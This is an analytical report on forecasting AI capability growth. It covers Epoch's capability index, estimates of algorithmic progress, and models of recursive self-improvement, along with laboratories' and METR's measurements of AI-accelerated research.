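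Epoch re-estimates the whole index as new benchmarks and models arrive, so scores change between editions. In the edition with data to December 2025, o3-pro had 148.8 points, slightly more than the forecast for September 2026. In the later edition it has 147.5, slightly less than the forecast. GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3. To keep editions comparable, Epoch holds the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fixed. Revisions of about a point can change the month in which a model passes a given level, but they are too small to explain an error of 19 points.

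The exercise is slightly unfair, because the ECI did not exist in June 2024 and Epoch estimated the old slope with later data. Ho and colleagues ran a similar test from the start of September 2024, a date they chose to make extrapolation look as bad as possible. Their forecast was only slightly too low over the following year. The results differ partly because Ho and colleagues forecast over a shorter period and fitted the slope to a longer record. A break in the trend that causes only a small error in a one-year forecast may cause a large error in a longer one.

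### Forecasts that started from the new method

Some forecasters predicted progress from what they knew about reasoning training and planned spending rather than from the trend line. In Epoch AI's essay, written in early 2025, Erdil predicted an acceleration. He expected new models to use around 3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than ten times as many as GPT-4, and perhaps a hundred times more reinforcement learning for reasoning than earlier models.

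Erdil assumed that better algorithms had doubled the value of each unit of compute every five months. Ten times as much compute is 3.3 doublings, so it should be worth about 17 months of algorithmic progress. Another ten months of algorithmic progress would follow by the end of the year, for a total of 27 months. He concluded that the rest of 2025 would bring more progress than the whole period since GPT-4.

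The ECI and METR's original task suite can test that claim. The table compares progress before and after o1, which was roughly the best model when Erdil wrote.

| Measure | From GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | From o1 to the best model at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 16.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 50% time horizon | 5 to 39 minutes, about sevenfold | 39 to 289 minutes, about sevenfold |

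He was nearly right about the amount. Time horizons grew as much in one year as they had in the previous 21 months, though the ECI fell somewhat short. His prediction was far more accurate than extending the old slope, which would have added only about 8 points to the ECI in 2025.

His reasons held up less well. GPT-4.5 was the large increase in training compute that he expected from OpenAI, but it scored below o1. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4.5, probably with less compute. Most of the gain seems to have come from reasoning training, which was the smaller part of his argument. He also expected models to remain weak at keeping track of long tasks, but METR's time horizons for multi-hour software tasks grew quickly.

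Barnett's forecast was less exact, but he identified the mechanism better. The reinforcement learning for R1 had cost very little, so he expected much better results once laboratories spent more. He thought the gains would be largest where a computer could easily check the answers, and that work such as video editing would lag behind. Epoch AI later found acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, as Barnett's argument implied. Few benchmarks in other subjects cover enough years to test whether progress was slower where answers are harder to check.

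GPT-5 reached a 50% time horizon of 2.3 hours on METR's original tasks, short of the eight hours that more optimistic forecasts had considered possible by August 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reviews the arguments for such fast progress and concludes that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster.

### The predicted slowdown

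In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Josh You used the same facts to argue that reasoning training could not keep growing so fast. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 four months after o1. Total training compute at the frontier was growing only about fourfold a year. Once reasoning training took up a large share of that total, it could grow no faster than the total.

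A rough version of the calculation shows how soon this might happen. You cited an estimate of about 6 × 10²³ operations for the reasoning stage of R1, while the largest training runs used over 10²⁶. Reasoning compute therefore had to grow about 170-fold to reach the size of a 10²⁶ run, and further because that size was itself increasing. If it grew tenfold every m months, the time to catch up would be

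log₁₀(170) / (1/m − log₁₀(4)/12) months

This gives about eight months for m = 3, 11 for m = 4 and 15 for m = 5. Josh You expected the two to meet by about 2026 and wrote that progress in reasoning models might then slow as well. TechRepublic stated this with more certainty than he did, under the headline *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025).

His forecast about compute was reasonable, since Grok 4 seems to have used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining by July 2025. But capability growth did not slow. The best ECI score rose by 14.7 points in the year after o3's release in April 2025 and by about 5 more from late April to early September 2026. Both rates are close to the trend of 14 points a year. He had allowed for this possibility, because he thought most of the progress might have come from new data or algorithms,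 in which case it could continue after compute growth slowed.

Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* similarly predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with time horizons returning to their earlier doubling time of seven months once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of the compute. Even then, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied. The ECI did not slow in the first eight months of 2026, but the predicted slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

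Erdil and You both understood that reasoning training was at an early and cheap stage. This was enough to predict rapid progress in 2025, but less useful for predicting when the progress would end, because that also depended on improvements in the method that neither could measure.

### How the new slope has done since

A slope fitted to data from after the change has so far predicted well. With data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI had been rising by 15.5 points a year since the bend. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 155.1 gives about 166 for 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 167. Epoch AI's September trend line, which uses no model released after 9 June, gives 165.3 for the same day, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8.

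Forecasters who went back to the older trend repeated the mistake of June 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes forecasts made early in 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The 2019 to 2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, the researcher's forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February.

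METR's data can't show much about the new slope after that, because even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The 80% horizons also look less reassuring than the 50% ones. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* saw a stagnant period after GPT-4, then a burst of improvement, then a return to the earlier slope after o3. The length of tasks that models could sometimes complete might therefore have kept growing faster than the length of tasks they could complete reliably.

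The old slope stopped fitting as soon as reasoning models arrived. The new slope has fit the ECI for about two years, apart from any further acceleration that began in 2026. That is long enough to justify using it to forecast the next several months. But there was no second change of method in those two years, so they provide no direct evidence that the slope would hold through one.

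## How much progress comes from algorithmic gains that are not directly measured

Whether AI progress would continue at its post-2024 rate after another change of method depends partly on what has produced that rate. Companies have trained models with more compute, and researchers have found better methods and data. A central estimate attributes about half of the progress to each, but nobody directly observes the contribution from methods and data. Analysts estimate how much progress the extra compute should have brought, subtract that from the progress they measured, and call the remainder algorithmic progress.

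When algorithmic progress is estimated as the gain left after subtracting the effect of compute, an error in the estimated effect of compute causes an equal and opposite error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Climate scientists mostly avoid this problem because they can calculate the forcing from greenhouse gases without using the temperature record.

Secrecy makes it harder to separate algorithmic gains from gains due to compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho writes that an analyst needs to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often don't disclose training compute, and few capability scores cover enough years. Too little is public about post-training compute for anyone to reliably estimate its trend.

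### Splitting the trend into compute and everything else

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The slope k sets how much capability a given percentage increase in compute adds, and b stands for everything else, mainly the quality of the methods and data.

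Estimating k required models that differed in compute but not in method. Meta had released three families of Llama models, each with four sizes trained the same way. The average slope across these families gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. The value of b, then calculated for each leading model, rose by 0.297 units a year.

These units come from the original version of the index, on which the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. If compute grows fivefold a year, the yearly gains are

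from compute: 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units, or 6.4 ECI points

from methods and data: 0.30 units, or 7.1 ECI points

The total of 0.57 is close to the observed 0.55, but this does not confirm the split. Because b is whatever remains after subtracting compute's contribution, a different k would have given nearly the same total.

The equation also implies that if b rises by 0.297 and capability C stays the same, the compute required falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. A model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations one year would take about 10²⁵ the next.

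The table repeats the calculation for each Llama family. The last column gives the rounded results that Ho and colleagues reported.

| Source of k | k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods and data | Share from methods and data | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 45% | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 51% | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
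| Average | 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 52% | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 67% | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The share from methods and data rises only from 45% to 67%, but the fall in compute grows from fourfold to twentyfold, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Two analysts could therefore report very different rates of algorithmic progress while agreeing fairly well about how much of the trend comes from that progress. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it.

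When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold a year. They also had to assume that k stays constant as methods change, because they had too little data to test this. If a new method makes each increase in compute more valuable, k rises, but the equation wrongly shows an increase in b instead.

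### Why the estimates disagree

Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises the best-known estimate, which comes from a 2024 study of language models. The study found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in total. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, so the study attributed more of the progress to compute than to algorithms.

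*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used METR's time horizons instead and estimated a rate of about 3.5-fold a year. Whitfill has also criticised the 2024 study for assuming that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Ho accepts that this could be a serious error and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

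Similar estimates of algorithmic progress can give false confidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that all fall between threefold and fourfold a year and argues that they describe different things. The first comes from the 2024 study of training compute, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from the price data in *The Price of Progress*, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

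MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates. They measure how quickly other developers can match an existing result. For each score on a benchmark index, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

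Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because a developer can train a small model on a large one's output, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute that went into the original. MIRI's rate can therefore help a government estimate how soon a small company could copy today's best model, but it doesn't measure how fast the best models would improve with fixed compute.

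Individual score levels in MIRI's full post gave improvements ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Small samples can produce absurd rates. For example, Epoch's compute estimates suggest that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, and a year at that rate would bring a 244-million-fold improvement. The commenter also pointed out that newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks. Yet the two sides' forecasts for the following year were not far apart. The commenter expected about a 13-fold improvement at one score level, and MIRI expected 20-fold overall.

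| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability of leading models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess in 2026) | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier results | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

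The first three ranges are 95% intervals or the spread between model families, and the last two are 80% intervals. The true rate seems unlikely to be close to zero, based on a single comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year from that pair.

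### Gains that grow with scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer design should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two networks have fairly similar structures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular inventions to find the source of such large estimates. The figures here come from the latest version of their paper.

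They began with ablations, in which they took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements since before the transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

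Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested:

- about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word
- about 3-fold for better datasets
- about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into fragments

The product of all four figures is about 76, which leaves a gap of nearly 300-fold to the 22,000 in the 2024 study.

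Most of that gap may exist because some inventions are worth more at larger scale. The most important is the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and has to carry forward whatever it needs to remember. A transformer compares all the words in a passage directly and can process them at the same time during training. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at many sizes and fitted the curve

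L − 1.9 = A × F^(−a)

where L is the error in predicting text, 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model could avoid, and A is a constant. The exponent a was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so extra compute reduced the transformer's error faster. The compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method needs more compute to match the new one, then grows as

gain ∝ F^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = F^0.28

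where F is the compute used by the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. In the experiments it was 7.9-fold at a high error and 29-fold at a lower one. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the fitted curves imply about 77-fold.

The second change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with a hundred times as much compute would build a model 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that size and text should grow about equally, so in this example each would increase tenfold. The older rule wastes little compute near the scale at which Kaplan and colleagues tested it, but more and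 more as models grow.

For a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the following gains. Gains multiply, so the shares use logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale (rounded) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

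These two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. When training with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from the same inventions may be as low as 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years. Much of the progress may therefore have come from two ideas becoming more valuable as companies bought more compute, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas.

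Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They compared the original transformer with rival translation systems and estimated that it gave a 20- to 50-fold gain. They also trained small language models at two sizes. Inventions they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, whereas those they expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. Two sizes of small model are a weak test, but the result fits Gundlach's.

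### The same models measured against two baselines

If gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method an analyst uses for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design every year, using more compute each time. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

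Both calculations are correct, and the company invented nothing in either case. If compute stopped growing, the algorithmic improvement would stop at once, but a forecaster who saw only the first calculation might expect it to continue at 63% a year. The zero depends on the mixture-of-experts gain being the same at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, cites two papers in which that gain also grows with compute, to sevenfold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.

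For this reconstruction, Gundlach and colleagues trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on eight graphics processors over three days, then extrapolated the fitted curves to compute budgets tens of thousands of times larger. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction changes the 3,360-fold total to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the small-scale measurements. The two scale-dependent changes remain the main source of progress throughout that range.

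The LSTM may also perform better than its curve shows, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and nobody has put the same effort into LSTMs. If better settings made the LSTM's curve steeper, the transformer's gain at large scale would shrink.

The transformer and Chinchilla scaling can explain much of the 22,000-fold gain up to 2023, but they are too old to explain the recent gains. The leading models in Ho and colleagues' data were already transformers, and nearly all of them came after Chinchilla, yet b has continued to rise by 0.30 units a year among models that used both. Better data and reasoning training are more likely explanations for this rise.

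### Better data or better models

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have gained more from better training data than from better algorithms. Companies spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it to laboratories, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge also expects the older Llama 2 to know more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, though nobody tests for this knowledge. Part of the measured gain in efficiency may therefore come from training models on what people care about and leaving out the rest.

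Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and text collections, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

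The modest gain from recipes agrees with the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that little of the progress in small models came from changes since the first transformers. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, after the switch from LSTMs, so it leaves out the largest architectural gain. The two results are therefore compatible, although the two groups seem to attribute progress to different sources.

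Combining the best text and the best recipe improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. As in the ablations, an analyst who estimated the total from separate improvements would overestimate it.

Patel and Han doubt that the result would hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot when developers remove poor text, while a large one can absorb poor text and still benefit from having more of it. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful at high compute. Patel and Han also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they kept the training of huge models from breaking down, a benefit that would not show up in a comparison between small models.

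Most of the data collections that Patel and Han compared are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and selecting more carefully from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains. Text written by models might extend the supply, but they did not test it. If pretraining has depended on better selection, the contribution of selection to b could fade even while developers continue to find better training methods.

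### Reasoning training as an equivalent amount of compute

Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have matched the gains from reasoning training, the 2024 change of method. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models without reasoning training. Based on that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was ten times as much, with a range of 1 to 100 times.

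At the sixfold yearly rate from the capability equation, a tenfold gain is about 15 months of algorithmic progress. This would explain why the ECI jumped in addition to rising faster.

DeepSeek's models allow a rough check. R1 scored 6.6 ECI points above V3, which is 0.28 units. With k at 0.168, matching that gain would take about five times as much compute. The true gain was probably larger, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model, so V3 already had some of the benefit.

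The tenfold figure combines gains from the training itself and from longer answers. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to each, whereas Ord attributed most of it to longer answers. The largest gains were in mathematics, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

The capability equation, like a trend line, reflects a new method only after someone releases a model that uses it, so it could not have predicted this jump.

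### What would happen if compute grew more slowly

The split is mainly useful for estimating what would happen if companies could no longer increase compute fivefold a year. Kwa and colleagues expected that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. How much they could compensate depends on whether better algorithms themselves require more compute.

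Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which they do. Researchers have to test their ideas, and in this model the compute available for experiments limits how many they can test. Algorithmic efficiency A and experimental compute E are related by

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ sets how much extra compute speeds up discovery and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. While E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growth at λ/β times that rate. If training compute and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon h follows

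growth of h = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in training compute. Everything on the right is then proportional to compute growth, so halving that growth halves the growth of horizons. When Whitfill and colleagues added the number of researchers as a second input, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

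The next table applies both assumptions to the ECI, using k = 0.168. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fivefold growth is about 2.2-fold.

| Growth of compute | ECI points per year if algorithmic gains don't need more compute | ECI points per year if they are proportional to compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 2.2-fold a year | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| None | 7.1 | 0 |

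If compute stopped growing and algorithmic gains continued as before, the rate of progress would fall by roughly half. With the other values of k, it would fall to between 45% and 67% of its current level. If the gains depend on compute, the fall would be much larger. The zero in the last row is a long-run limit. Researchers could still run experiments on existing computers, but under this model their discoveries would keep slowing down.

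Algorithmic progress also depends on compute because some inventions help more at larger scale, and their benefits stop growing when training runs do. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute actually grew, and about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. If recent gains depended on scale to the same extent, stopping compute growth would reduce the 7.1 points in the table to about 3.8. Even 3.8 may be too high, because most of the gain at constant compute came from one change, the switch to transformers.

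Forethought also gives a reason to expect faster algorithmic progress than this. Some inventions may only become noticeable above a certain scale. For example, reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If each increase in scale allows new kinds of improvement, laboratories may already have enough compute to find many that nobody could have found earlier. The past rate at small scale would then be a poor guide to future progress, and could be too high or too low.

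Whitfill and colleagues used their model to calculate how much a plausible slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. They based the slowdown on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. A 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month would be delayed by seven years. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the growth towards them would happen after the slowdown begins.

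These dates assume that horizons respond to compute the same way at every scale. In two families of open models, the relation was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes over four powers of ten, but it flattened somewhat at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this flattening, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. They also fitted the model to steady growth from 2019 to 2025, which leaves out most of the recent speed-up.

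GPT-5's smaller training run is consistent with Whitfill's argument, because the argument depends on a company's total research compute, and OpenAI's was still growing. METR's finding that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up is harder to reconcile with the argument.

The historical record can't show which column of the table is right, because compute has grown quickly throughout the period these studies cover, and both columns predict the same thing as long as it does. Analysts could distinguish between them if compute growth slowed for a year or two while researchers kept working, but OpenAI's projections suggest that this might not happen until about 2028.

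## Whether AI systems doing AI research would break the trend again

Until recently, human researchers found nearly all the methods that improved AI systems. Reasoning training made capability grow faster in 2024, but the resulting models did little to find the next method. If AI systems take over more of the research, a better model will find improvements sooner, and those improvements will produce a still better model. This is usually called recursive self-improvement.

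### When feedback fades and when it accelerates

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the loop with a growth equation. A simplified version is

dA/dt = c × A^(1 − β + φ), so the growth rate of A = c × A^(φ − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and c is research staff and computers, which stay fixed. As in Whitfill's model, β sets how quickly research gets harder. The new term, φ, is the strength of the feedback. If φ is 0.3, a 1% gain in efficiency improves models enough to speed up research by 0.3%.

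The outcome depends on whether φ is larger than β. In the table, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months in every case.

| Feedback compared with difficulty | φ − β | Months for each of the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker: progress fades | −0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| Equal: exponential growth | 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Stronger: progress accelerates | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. No real process can do that, so the feedback would have to weaken eventually, but efficiency would already have grown 16-fold in 31 months.

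Cunningham and colleagues call the third case self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no extra staff or computers. In industries from farming to semiconductors, research has become harder too quickly for this to happen, so steady progress has required ever more effort. AI companies have increased their effort very fast, so rapid progress alone does not show that φ is large.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares the strength of the feedback (φ) with the rate at which research gets harder (β). When it exceeds 1, improvements amplify each other. This can start before anyone notices an acceleration. For example, if φ exceeds β by 0.05, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the growth rate by only 12%.

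### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI has already reached this point. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(g_A / g_R) × s × r > 1

The four inputs are:

- g_A, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. They assume that efficiency triples every year, so g_A = ln 3.
- g_R, the growth rate of research effort. Staff and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so g_R is also ln 3.
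- s, the number of ECI points that a model gains when efficiency rises 2.7-fold. They use 6.5.
- r, the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. Almost no direct evidence exists for it.

The first two inputs cancel, so the condition holds if r is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about one or two ECI points higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if each of those points raised its research productivity by more than that 15%.

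Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated r by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of 15%, and the staff probably overestimated the gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

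The 15% threshold is less sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress than it looks. Better methods add g_A × s ECI points each year, which is 7.1 here. Ho and colleagues' estimates also give 7.1, with faster growth in efficiency but a smaller gain in capability from each improvement, so the threshold stays at 15%. Their other estimates, which attribute 45% to 67% of progress to methods and data, move it only to between 18% and 12%.

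The growth of research effort is a larger uncertainty. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing tenfold a year and progress has not sped up, the threshold would be about 32%. The value of r may also be rising. In a note on the paper, two of its authors call the estimate very loose and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration (METR, 2026).

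### What could weaken the loop

AI may help with only some parts of AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55% of what it was. Even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50%. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could also improve the other process.

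Research could also run short of compute for experiments, good data or human judgment about which ideas to try. Phil Trammell writes in a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* that even millions of virtual researchers might be limited by how well they could divide their work and combine the results.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that may quickly pick the low-hanging apples but be unable to reach the rest. A METR test gives this comparison some support. Volunteers had made a small language model train 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. According to the technology site The Decoder, six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. The test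 was hard because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI is doing more of their research. The table compares their figures with one that Epoch AI calculated from the code of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
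| Code merged per person per day at Anthropic | 1 (average for 2021 to 2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Productivity with AI, as Anthropic's staff judged it | About 4-fold (April 2026) | About 12-fold (autumn 2026) |
| Daily AI spending for the median OpenAI researcher | Near $0 (February 2026) | About $600 (late August 2026) |
| Working days with very-high-effort code merged into Codex | About 2% (second quarter of 2025) | About 8% (second quarter of 2026) |

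OpenAI also said in September that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The spending figures come from a chart in OpenAI's report that Willison (2026) reproduced. He guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In November OpenAI rated that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the first model it had released to reach its High threshold for self-improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

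All of these measures could rise much faster than the rate of discovery. Spending measures what goes into research, and a model can lead a lot of routine work without finding anything important. The code figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is hard to interpret because coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026) tried several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him.

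Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May, criticised its small sample and wording, and noted that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

Even if the 12-fold figure is right, it falls short of Cunningham's threshold of 15% per ECI point. In September Anthropic's best public model scored 164 on the ECI, 22 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its best internal model was stronger still, so a 12-fold gain works out to at most 12% per point. The latest step could be an exception, because staff reported twice as large a gain from the newest internal model as from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those two models are less than about five ECI points apart, that step alone would exceed the threshold.

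### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its public report in August said that AI had made research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

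The review was part of METR's wider investigation of Anthropic, in which staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. Their best estimate was that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmark scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

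METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, even though staff thought it made them 12 times as productive. Either staff greatly overestimated AI's help, or most of that help went to work that was not limiting progress.

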